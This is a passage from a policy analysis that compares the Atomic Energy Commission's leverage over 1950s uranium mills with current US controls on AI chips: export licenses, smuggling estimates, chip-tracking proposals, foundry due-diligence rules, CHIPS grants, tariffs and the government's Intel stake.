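The independent miners' suit has more to do with the AEC. A jury found that the two companies had conspired to hold down the price of vanadium ore. Both had paid 21 cents a pound for the vanadium in 2% ore until 1942 and 31 cents after that. The jury thought the price should have been 40 cents up to March 1948 and 35 cents from then until 1958. The Tenth Circuit accepted the finding of a conspiracy but rejected damages for ore bought after April 11, 1948, when the AEC published its own minimum of 31 cents. The judges reasoned the companies could not have controlled a price that the government was supporting. They added that 23 companies had come to operate uranium plants on the Plateau and none had paid more than the minimum.

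That reasoning fits the late 1950s better than 1950, when the same two companies ran all the private mills. A minimum price protected miners from lower offers and still let the companies pay more. The AEC's price for vanadium then became the most that anyone would pay.

### Whether the contracts could have required safe mines

The AEC could have required safe mines in its contracts, and some of its own staff advised it to. European uranium miners had been dying of lung cancer for decades, and researchers suspected radon, a radioactive gas that builds up in underground mines. *The Uranium Miners*, a chapter of the 1995 report by the federal Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), says that in 1948 Merril Eisenbud, an industrial hygienist in the AEC's New York office, and his office recommended writing health requirements into the contracts with mine operators. The office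 was already doing something similar for beryllium, a toxic metal used in bombs. After newspapers reported deaths around beryllium plants, the AEC set exposure limits, and the New York office insisted that every plant processing beryllium for the agency meet them. No one developed beryllium disease after the limits were in place.

The AEC's medical and raw materials divisions rejected the idea for uranium, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act gave the agency no authority over health in the mines. ACHRE did not find the early legal opinions, but it found AEC lawyers repeating the argument in the late 1950s. The argument seems weak, since a buyer can set conditions on what it buys without the power to regulate the seller, and the AEC's authority over private beryllium plants was also in doubt. ACHRE attributes the difference to the timing of the diseases. Beryllium disease appeared soon after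 exposure and caused a public outcry, whereas lung cancer took ten years or more to develop. Eisenbud also believed that the AEC moved uranium buying from New York to Washington to keep health out of it. But Albrethsen and McGinley date the Washington division that took over the buying to October 1947, before he made his recommendation.

The AEC had the means to carry out Eisenbud's proposal. Its mill contracts already set the minimum price for ore from mines it had no contract with, and larger sellers had to account for how they spent the development allowance in Circular 5. A ventilation allowance could have worked the same way. In 1949 A. E. Gorman, an AEC sanitary engineer, suggested a contract clause even if it raised production costs. In 1956 Eisenbud told an AEC advisory committee that if the price did not cover ventilation, "we will have to change the price." Enforcing such a clause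 in hundreds of small mines would have been much harder than checking a few beryllium plants, and federal officials could not enter private mines without the owner's permission. But a contract could have made that permission a condition of sale. Most small mines had no ventilation until the 1960s or later, and ACHRE blames the years of inaction for hundreds of early deaths.

### The six conditions in 1950 and 1960

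A government has the most leverage over an industry through one stage of its supply chain when six conditions hold: few companies operate the stage, new ones find it hard to enter, the industry cannot bypass it, and the government can measure its output, is its main buyer and has legal authority over its operators. The table shows how well uranium milling met each condition, using Albrethsen and McGinley's dates for each mill.

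| Condition | 1950 | 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Few operators | Met: two companies ran five of the six mills | Partly met: about 20 companies ran about 25 mills |
| No way round the stage | Met | Met |
| Measurable output | Met for concentrate | Met for concentrate |
| A dominant buyer | Met by law | Met in practice |
| Home jurisdiction | Met | Met |
| Difficult entry | Met: few companies had the skills, ore and money | Met: the AEC offered few new contracts |

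The small number of operators made the industry easy to supervise, but in 1950 it left the AEC dependent on two companies. By 1960 the AEC had enough mills to do without any one of them, and still few enough for one office at Grand Junction to administer their contracts. But production was concentrated, with four mills (Kermac, Bluewater, Homestake-Sapin and Moab) supplying 46% of the concentrate over the whole program.

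Entering uranium milling was difficult in both the mid-1950s and 1960, but for different reasons. The Shawano Development Corporation tried to enter in the mid-1950s with a small plant at Baggs, Wyoming. Its first process failed, but after converting the plant it made about 1,000 pounds of concentrate, which the AEC bought. Shawano then asked for a contract to build a full-sized mill, but it had too little ore and money. By 1960 plenty of companies knew how to mill uranium, but even a company with ore and money could be kept out because the AEC did not want its output.

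Almost no one bypassed the mills. The AEC offered a $10,000 bonus for 20 tons of ore containing at least 20% uranium oxide, and only one company ever collected it. In April 1958, two days before the offer ended, the Lisbon Uranium Corporation delivered about 22 tons from near Moab. The ore was so rich that the AEC crushed it and sent it straight to its processing plant at Fernald, Ohio. Ordinary ore contained about a hundredth as much uranium and had to go through a mill.

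Every mill was in the United States and needed a government license. A 1959 law let states take over the licensing, but that did not affect the AEC's position as buyer. By 1960, the right to sell privately had not affected that position either.

The AEC could measure concentrate to within a small fraction of a percent, so it could enforce any term that affected the weight or the assay. Enforcing other terms required information about the mines. The AEC could not tell from a drum of concentrate which mine the ore came from, so after 1962 it had to enforce its allocations through ore purchase agreements that it approved mine by mine. It also could not tell whether the miners had been breathing radon, which it could have learned only by sending someone into the mine.

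## Controlling AI chips one at a time

The AEC seldom had to track individual loads of ore, because almost all the ore went to mills that sold to the AEC. For AI, the United States instead controls the finished product, the AI chip. These chips are processors that do a huge number of multiplications at once, and companies install thousands of them to train and run AI models. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted exports of the best ones to China.

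### How an export license works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants the licenses. It first looks at how powerful a chip is, using a score called total processing performance (TPP). The bureau gives the formula in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the numbers

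A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts it as two operations, which is why the score includes a factor of 2. A chip that does 1,000 trillion of them a second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 1,000 × 8 = 16,000, about the same as the H100 and H200, two widely used chips from the American company Nvidia.

The strictest controls cover chips that score 4,800 or more. They also cover chips that score as low as 1,600 if their performance density, roughly the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a company could replace one powerful chip with several small ones that each scored below 4,800.

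The bureau then looks at the destination and the buyer. An exporter needs a license to send a controlled chip to China or any other country under a US arms embargo, and the bureau normally reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The same presumption applies when the buyer is in another country but its parent company is based in one of these countries, so a Chinese firm cannot get around the rule by ordering through a foreign subsidiary.

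In January 2026 the bureau made an exception for some chips going to China, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It now considers applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and exchanges less than 6,500 gigabytes of data a second with its memory. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's newer chips do not. The exporter must certify that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their own chips as a result
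- the total computing power of that model sent to China will be at most half of what American customers have received
- no military, intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or use them remotely
- the buyer screens its own customers and keeps the chips physically secure
- an independent American laboratory will test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The laboratory test resembles the AEC's assay of concentrate. The laboratory checks a sample from each batch to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims. But the AEC owned the uranium after the assay, whereas a chip exporter delivers the chips to a customer abroad, and no test can show who will have them a year later.

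Some newer conditions therefore apply after the sale. Under the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, if a foreign data center buys chips legally and later starts supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, its owner or operator must get a license for the chips it already has. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this applies to anyone who holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale.

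The November rule also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also formally abolished a January 2025 plan, which the government had never enforced, to require licenses for these chips worldwide.

### What China may buy and what it has received

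In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese buyers had licenses but that deliveries were still negligible. Deliveries then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping them, but she did not explain why.

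The Chinese government may have been part of the reason. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which draws on Reuters. But Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and has restricted imports of the H200. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

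These figures are hard to reconcile. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, which fits the reports of 10,000 for each of several companies but falls far short of 600,000. The sales figure also includes other products of the same generation (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026), so the number of H200s sold was probably lower still. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the 600,000 count is too high.

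An export license lets a company sell but doesn't require anyone to buy. The AEC's mill contracts committed both sides, so the agency could use them to increase production as well as to limit it. The US government can use licenses to keep chips out of China, but not to make Chinese companies buy American chips.

Congress may soon narrow what the bureau can allow. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress more say over changes to the export rules. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach this bill and two others to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one.

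### How many chips there are

Companies sell many models of AI chip, so researchers convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent.

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates AI chip sales from company revenue statements and earnings calls. Its figures add up to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has multiplied by about 2.5 each year since 2024. If sales grew at that rate throughout, about 12 million of the 20 million would have been sold in 2025, and roughly 30 million more would be sold in 2026.

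The number of physical chips is smaller, because newer models count for more than one H100. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs used by Google, together equal to 2 million H100s, or 2.5 H100s per chip. If every chip sold in 2026 were that powerful, 30 million H100-equivalents would be 12 million chips. By this rough estimate, a government tracking every new chip would have to add millions to its records each year while still tracking the old ones.

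### How many chips reach China illegally

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, used a probability model based on known cases to estimate the total for 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had traced, then estimated a larger total to allow for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records.

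| Estimate | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, from a model | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median about 140,000 |
| Epoch AI, traced cases only | Through 2025 | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, including undetected smuggling | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 |
| Epoch AI, from customs records | 2024–2025 | More than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia |

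The CNAS estimate and Epoch's larger total both depend on how many cases investigators found, so they could be wrong in the same direction. The customs comparison provides a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The records could also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and the comparison covers only one route.

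Epoch's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is about 3% of the chips sold worldwide, but roughly a third of China's total computing power. Smuggling a small share of the chips sold can therefore matter a great deal to a buyer with few legal sources. The 600,000 chips reportedly held in Hong Kong would give China almost as much computing power as Epoch's median estimate.

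In the largest case prosecutors have described, the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China. The charges are not convictions. This account comes from *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Justice Department has also described several cases in which one company bought the chips and another shipped them on to China.

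Resale makes these chips difficult to police. The bureau examines the first buyer, but a chip works for years and can be resold many times. The chips are also small. Many AI servers hold eight, so even 660,000 chips would fit in 82,500 servers, which look much like the ones companies ship legally every day.

### Checking where the chips are

The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills attached to the defense package, would require exporters to have a way to detect diverted chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, lists three options: inspecting data centers, having companies attest to where their chips are, or having the chips send location signals.

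The time a signal takes to reach a chip and return can reveal the chip's rough location because nothing travels faster than light. Suppose a trusted server sends a message to a chip and gets the reply two thousandths of a second later. The round trip can be at most 373 miles, so the chip must be within 186 miles of the server. The reply has to come from the chip itself, which designers could ensure by storing a secret key inside it. A chip that was switched off would not reply, which would be suspicious but would not show where it had gone.

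The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, although they put nothing in writing. Three companies that develop tracking technology have supported the bill and admit they would benefit from it.

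Nvidia has since moved toward tracking its chips on its own. The week its chief executive testified to Congress, it announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use software that can report its chips' locations for US government audits. Eastland writes that the requirement covers neoclouds, newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Nvidia did not explain in the announcement how it would check other buyers.

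Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. Suppose a data center has 10,000 licensed chips and has secretly sold 100 of them. An inspector who checks the serial numbers in 100 randomly chosen slots has a 63% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.99^100). Checking 300 slots raises the chance to 95%. This works only if the owner cannot get the missing chips back before the inspector arrives.

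Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, makes a similar objection to the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version allows "periodic" audits, but Rehman argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. Rehman, who has no legal background, also objects that the government could wait up to a year after the act became law before requiring any of these measures.

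### Chips compared with uranium

Rehman's comparison with nuclear inspections is useful for deciding how to conduct an audit, but less useful for judging how serious a missing item is. A missing chip can be used immediately in another data center, while missing uranium still has to be processed at one of a few large plants before anyone can make a weapon from it.

Uranium ore was even less useful on its own. Hundreds of shippers supplied it, so it would have been hard to control truck by truck, but it was almost worthless unless a mill took it. When the AEC kept a miner from using another mill, as it did with the Industrial Uranium Company, the miner had no black market to turn to.

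Smugglers can sell an AI chip because it is a finished product. In that respect it resembles a drum of uranium concentrate, but the AEC bought almost every drum, so it did not need to track them in private hands. The US government buys only some of the world's AI chips. Thousands of private owners hold the rest, and the government must persuade or force them to report.

A single chip is still not much use for building the most powerful AI models, which takes thousands of chips, fast connections between them and a large supply of electricity. The November rule therefore counts chips in bulk, applying when a data center supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

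Electricity use could help a government find large groups of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would need 70 megawatts before cooling, which would be hard to hide from a power company. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But 750 chips need only about half a megawatt, which an ordinary industrial building can use. Companies can also run finished AI models on small groups of chips in separate places, so smuggled chips are useful even to a buyer who never gets enough to train a leading model.

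## Chip factories compared with uranium mills

AI chips are hard to track after they are sold, but before that they pass through only a few factories. Those factories are the closest counterpart to the uranium mills. The industry calls a chip factory a fab, and a company that makes chips to other companies' designs a foundry. The largest foundry is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

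The AEC steered the mills mainly by buying their uranium. The US government buys few AI chips directly, so it uses export rules, tariffs, construction grants and a stake in an American chipmaker.

### How an AI chip is made

A designer such as Nvidia or AMD works out how to connect billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and sends the layout to a chip factory, or fab. Most AI chip designers own no fabs.

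The fab prints the layout onto a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. Lithography machines project each layer of the pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines etch the silicon or add material. After dozens of layers and about three months, the wafer holds rows of identical rectangles called dies. Chipmakers name each process generation by a size in nanometers (nm), and a smaller number means more transistors per square millimeter. The most advanced processes use extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can print with it.

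The processor also needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies with thousands of vertical wires running through them. Three companies make nearly all HBM.

In the last step, advanced packaging, a company mounts the processor dies and several stacks of memory side by side on a thin base that connects them. TSMC packages most of the leading AI chips itself, and specialist packaging companies take some of the overflow.

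TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026. Counterpoint Research put it at 73% in the first quarter. IDC (2026) expects 44% for the whole year, using a wider measure that also counts companies that make chips of their own design.

| Stage | Main companies | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
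| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | The only supplier |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), SMIC (China) | 72.5%, 5.9% and 5.4% of foundry revenue, according to TrendForce |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Three companies make nearly all of it |
| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC, then specialists such as ASE (Taiwan) and Amkor (United States) | TSMC does most of it |

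The foundry figures include cheap chips for televisions and cars, so TSMC's share of AI chips is probably higher. In the uranium program, by comparison, the four largest mills together supplied 46% of the concentrate.

TSMC has competitors that can make advanced chips. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Samsung and Intel both had 2 nm products on the market early that year, before TSMC did. But these were processors for phones and laptops, and replacing TSMC as a supplier of AI chips takes much more than one working product.

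### How American rules reach a fab in Taiwan

The uranium mills were in the United States, but TSMC's main chip factories are in Taiwan. The US government has leverage over those factories through the equipment they use.

Since October 2022, American export rules have covered some chips that foreign companies make abroad. A chip falls under the rules if a company makes it directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant with a major component that is a direct product of that technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that nobody can produce advanced chips without American technology, software and tools. TSMC therefore needs an American license to deliver a powerful AI chip made in Taiwan to a Chinese customer, even though neither company is American.

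The rule lets the government stop a delivery without buying any wafers. TSMC has good reason to obey, because it could not keep its advanced lines running for long without American machines, spare parts and software.

At first the rule was hard for fabs to apply because whether a chip needs a license depends on its computing performance, which a fab does not necessarily know. Some contracts barred fabs from analyzing customers' design files, and the bureau says performance is hard to judge from those files anyway. In 2023 it told fabs to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a modest die and have another company package it into something more powerful.

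The problem became public in late 2024, when analysts took apart an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei. They found a die that TSMC had apparently made for a different Chinese customer. The United States had for years barred TSMC from supplying Huawei.

### Making the fab check its customers

Since January 2025, the bureau has required fabs to presume that any processor or other logic chip made on a 16 or 14 nm process, or a more advanced one, is a restricted AI chip for data centers. A fab that can't overcome this presumption may have to apply for a license.

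The original rule allowed three ways to overcome it:

- The designer is on a list of approved companies, or has temporary "authorized" status because it is based in Taiwan or certain partner countries and gives the fab information about itself.
- The fab packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
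- A packaging company on another approved list does the packaging and gives the same attestation.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The fab estimates the transistor count itself, so it doesn't have to trust the customer's figure. It multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimeter. If a process fits 100 million, a die of 250 square millimeters counts as 25 billion transistors, which is under the limit. If a customer plans to put two of these dies in one package, the total is 50 billion and the chip is presumed to be restricted. This is why the rule covers packagers as well as fabs.

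The bureau's first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Boeing, and its first list of packagers had 24. For authorized designers, which the government has not yet vetted, the fab must complete a questionnaire and report each quarter on the restricted chips it sold them. On the questionnaire, the fab must answer whether a customer has named a freight forwarder as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much.

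Designers originally had to apply for approval by April 2026 to keep their authorized status. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31. After that, a designer can be authorized only for the 180 days following its application. BIS estimated that the extra time would bring in 75 more requests and add 20 companies to the approved list.

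In November 2026 the bureau tightened the presumption in the same rule that restricted foreign data centers. Designers based in China and several other groups of countries can no longer overcome the presumption by using a trusted packager, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). The bureau will accept comments until January 19, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so the rule could still change.

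TSMC reacted to the new rules within a day. It will halt some Chinese orders for chips at 16 nm and below unless the customers get American licenses, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. Chinese designers will mostly be limited to 28 and 40 nm processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it knew of the rules and would comply where they applied.

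Of the mill contract's terms, the conditions that the AEC passed on to miners most closely resemble the rules for chip fabs. The AEC used the mills to set terms for hundreds of miners. Similarly, the bureau uses a few fabs to check hundreds of designers, and it decides which designers can order advanced chips without a license. But the fab rules offer designers nothing like the price that the AEC's early clauses guaranteed miners. The rules also cost the government almost nothing, while the AEC paid for its conditions through the price of concentrate.

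### Deliveries and prices

Until 1958 a mill had to deliver its entire output to the AEC. US export rules give the government no comparable claim on a chip factory's output. The closest provision is in the January 2026 policy on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, which requires the exporter to certify that its order will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

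This condition binds the exporter, such as Nvidia, but not TSMC. It may also be hard to meet. TrendForce reports that TSMC's 5/4 nm and 3 nm lines, one of which makes Nvidia's H200, were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026. Each wafer of H200s for China therefore uses capacity that another customer, possibly an American one, would have used.

The government has no say in the price of chips either. The AEC bargained with each mill over price, starting from the mill's estimated costs, but TSMC sets its own prices. By March 2026 it had raised its wafer prices by more than 5%, according to IDC. With its advanced production lines full, it has little reason to give any customer a discount.

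### Grants and tariffs

The nearest American equivalent to a mill contract is an award under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, because both sides take on obligations. The Commerce Department pays part of the cost of a fab in the United States, usually as the company reaches agreed milestones. The company also agrees not to expand advanced chipmaking significantly in China for ten years. The government can therefore withhold the next payment if a recipient falls behind schedule, but it cannot use the award to choose the fab's customers.

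A mill contract covered the cost of the plant through the price of the concentrate, so the company got its money back only by producing. CHIPS grants help pay for the plant and leave the company to find buyers. The grants are also small compared with what the biggest companies spend. The U.S. Department of Commerce awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in 2024 for its fabs in Arizona. By July 2026 TSMC had raised its planned American investment by another $100 billion to $265 billion, according to the department's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The grant would cover about 2.5% of that.

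The department credits the increase to the trade deal that the United States and Taiwan announced in January 2026. That month President Trump also imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow category of advanced chips. His proclamation (Federal Register, 2026) described a second phase, with broader tariffs and relief for companies that invest in American chip production. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has since repeated that plan, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

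So far the tariff has hardly affected AI. It exempts chips for American data centers, and Hsiao (2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*) calculates that $143.2 billion worth of processors entered the country almost tariff-free in the first half of 2026. The government was due to review the exemption by July 1 but had published nothing by late August (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*).

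The broader tariffs had not appeared by late November, and Taiwan had already limited what they could cost. Taiwan's chips will enter duty-free up to a quota and face a tariff of at most 15% beyond it, according to udn's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*, a Taiwanese news report. A separate round of tariffs proposed that month exempts chips and the ASML lithography machines that TSMC imports for its American fabs (Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*).

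Importers pay tariffs, so tariffs can influence fabs only indirectly, by making it more profitable for TSMC to build in Arizona than to ship from Taiwan. But a tariff high enough to force that change would raise the cost of the data centers that the government wants American companies to build, which probably explains the exemptions.

### The stake in Intel

The AEC owned the Monticello mill and decided what ore it treated. The US government's nearest equivalent is a minority stake in Intel, which designs chips and makes them in its own fabs.

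Intel had been promised about $11 billion in CHIPS Act grants. Tom's Hardware reported that the money depended on Intel meeting goals for advanced processes and building new fabs, including one in Ohio. In August 2025 the government agreed to take stock in return for money it had not yet paid. Fortune (2025) quotes President Trump's account of his request: "I think you should pay us 10% of your company."

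The government received 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, according to Bloomberg's *US Takes Nearly 10% Intel Stake, Clinching Unorthodox Deal* (2025). It paid $8.9 billion, or about $20.50 a share. CHIPS Act grants that Intel had already won supplied $5.7 billion of this, according to the company's announcement in I-Connect007's *Intel, Trump Administration Reach Historic Agreement* (2025). The rest came from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military.

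Its Intel shares give the government little control. It has no seat on the board and must vote with the board on most matters, according to BetaNews. The agreement also removed the terms of the earlier grants that let the government recover its money or share in Intel's profits. The government gave up leverage in that respect, because it could previously withhold payments from a company that missed its targets.

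One term does affect what Intel can do with its fabs. If Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51%, the government can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. When Intel's shares trade above $20, that would dilute the other shareholders, so they have a reason to oppose selling the fabs. The government cannot order Intel to reserve its lines for particular customers, try out a new process or share its costs, all of which the AEC could do at Monticello.

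### How long a fab takes to build

In the 1950s companies opened new uranium mills about 10 to 16 months after signing a contract.

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, began construction in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024, four and a half years after the announcement. Intel broke ground in Ohio in September 2022 and hoped to open in 2025, but by early 2025 it expected to finish the first fab there in 2030.

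| Plant | Started | Producing | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuba City mill | Contract, July 1955 | June 1956 | 11 months |
| Gunnison mill | Contract, November 1956 | January 1958 | 14 months |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab | Announced, May 2020 | Late 2024 | About 55 months |
| Intel's first Ohio fab | Groundbreaking, September 2022 | 2030 or later (forecast in 2025) | At least 7 years |

The AEC raised its yearly uranium purchases sevenfold in the four years after June 1955, mostly by contracting for new mills. A government that signed a similar contract for a fab today would wait about four years just for its first wafers, and it would have to guess which process AI chips will need by then. Grants and tariffs are therefore slow ways to increase output, even when they work. Export rules affect fabs that already exist, which is why TSMC could change its orders within a day.

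Slow construction also keeps new companies out. In 1960 the AEC controlled entry to milling by refusing contracts. The US government cannot block new fabs this way, and outside China it is encouraging companies to build more of them. It tries to limit China's entry by restricting exports of chipmaking machines, but it needs Dutch cooperation because the most important machines come from the Netherlands.

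China already has a large foundry, SMIC, which makes AI chips for Huawei without extreme ultraviolet machines. A Chinese designer that TSMC turns away can go there if it can get a place in the queue and accept a worse chip. SMIC's revenue grew 20% in one quarter of 2026, and Counterpoint Research attributes that record quarter mainly to strong local demand and to orders that foreign foundries could not take. Those figures cover all of SMIC's chips, though, and much of the growth came from computer parts and memory.

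### The six conditions applied to fabs

The next table compares advanced fabs in 2026 with the uranium mills in 1960, when the AEC's position was strongest.

| Condition | Uranium mills, 1960 | Advanced fabs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few operators | Partly met: about 20 companies | Met: TSMC dominates, with Samsung, Intel and SMIC behind it |
| No way round the stage | Met | Mostly met: SMIC is a weaker alternative for Chinese designers |
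| Measurable output | Met for concentrate | Partly met: a fab can count transistors but cannot see how buyers will use a chip |
| A dominant buyer | Met in practice | Not met |
| Home jurisdiction | Met | Partly met: the main fabs are in Taiwan but depend on American tools |
| Difficult entry | Met: the AEC offered few new contracts | Met: fabs take years and cost billions of dollars |

The lack of a government buyer like the AEC matters most if a government wants something made. TSMC's revenue was nearly $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If the US government had spent the $8.9 billion it put into Intel on TSMC's chips that quarter instead, it would have been a large customer but would still have supplied less than 25% of the revenue.

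TSMC's other customers, such as Apple and Nvidia, weaken a government's influence over it much less if the government only wants TSMC to turn someone away. Those customers want more advanced chips than TSMC can make, so it can probably resell the capacity that a Chinese designer loses. In 1960 a uranium mill had no customer except the AEC, so it had to obey to survive. TSMC can obey the export rules at little cost while demand lasts. If its lines were half empty, it would have more reason to press Washington for exceptions.

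The fabs' location in Taiwan is a more serious weakness. American authority over TSMC depends on the company's need for American tools and on Taiwan's cooperation. A war or blockade could cut the United States off from the fabs and leave it unable to use its leverage. The government could also threaten to cut off tools only sparingly, because American companies need TSMC's chips as much as TSMC needs the tools. TSMC's new Arizona fabs will bring some production under American jurisdiction, but only gradually.

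### For and against control at the fab

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued for acting through fabs in its January 2025 rule. Only a few companies can make these chips, so a small number of reports can cover a much larger number of designers and packagers. The bureau argued that acting through fabs also keeps compliance costs low. Fabs are also best placed to notice something wrong. A fab knows immediately which process it is using, even if a customer lies about a chip's performance.

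A rough calculation supports the first point. The earlier estimate of 12 million AI chips for 2026 assumed that each equals 2.5 H100s. Suppose each chip contains two dies the size of the H100's, which measures 814 square millimeters, so that a wafer has room for about 63 dies. If 60% of the dies work, the year's chips would need about 635,000 wafers, or 53,000 a month. That is about a third of the 165,000 wafers a month that IDC gives as TSMC's target for its 3 nm process alone. TSMC could report on most of the wafers from its production records, while a government tracking the finished chips would have to find thousands of owners.

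Critics mostly object that the rule covers many harmless chips. Fabs have made 16 and 14 nm chips for about a decade, and the chips go into phones, televisions and cars as well as data centers. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC had also held shipments for designers outside China while it checked their compliance, according to The Vanguard USA, which notes that TSMC has not confirmed this. An unnamed source told Nikkei that the delays would hurt many start-ups in Asia.

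Other companies in friendly countries face similar trouble. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, says Israeli designers cannot qualify for authorized status, so any that are not already approved face immediate disruption. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports fears that Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers will lose business because the November rule sharply cut back the quick route for chips from third countries. According to 이, the route was cut back because Chinese companies could use shell companies in those countries to order advanced chips.

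The AEC faced a milder version of this problem. Every pound of concentrate was the same product and went to the same buyer, so it could regulate all of a mill's output without disturbing other industries. A fab makes phone processors and AI chips on the same lines. The bureau can set a low transistor limit, which delays many ordinary products, or a high one, which lets some AI chips through.

Fab controls also don't cover the chips that companies already have, about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. And an approved designer can sell its chips to a data center that rents them to anyone. TSMC can refuse to make a chip, but once it has sold one, it can't tell what its customer's customer is doing with it two years later. The company that runs the data center is much better placed to find out.

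## Cloud companies compared with uranium mills

Most AI chips go to data centers owned by five American companies, which the industry calls hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. A government could try to use them as the AEC used the mills, by setting terms that a few large companies then apply to everyone they deal with.

### What hyperscalers do with chips

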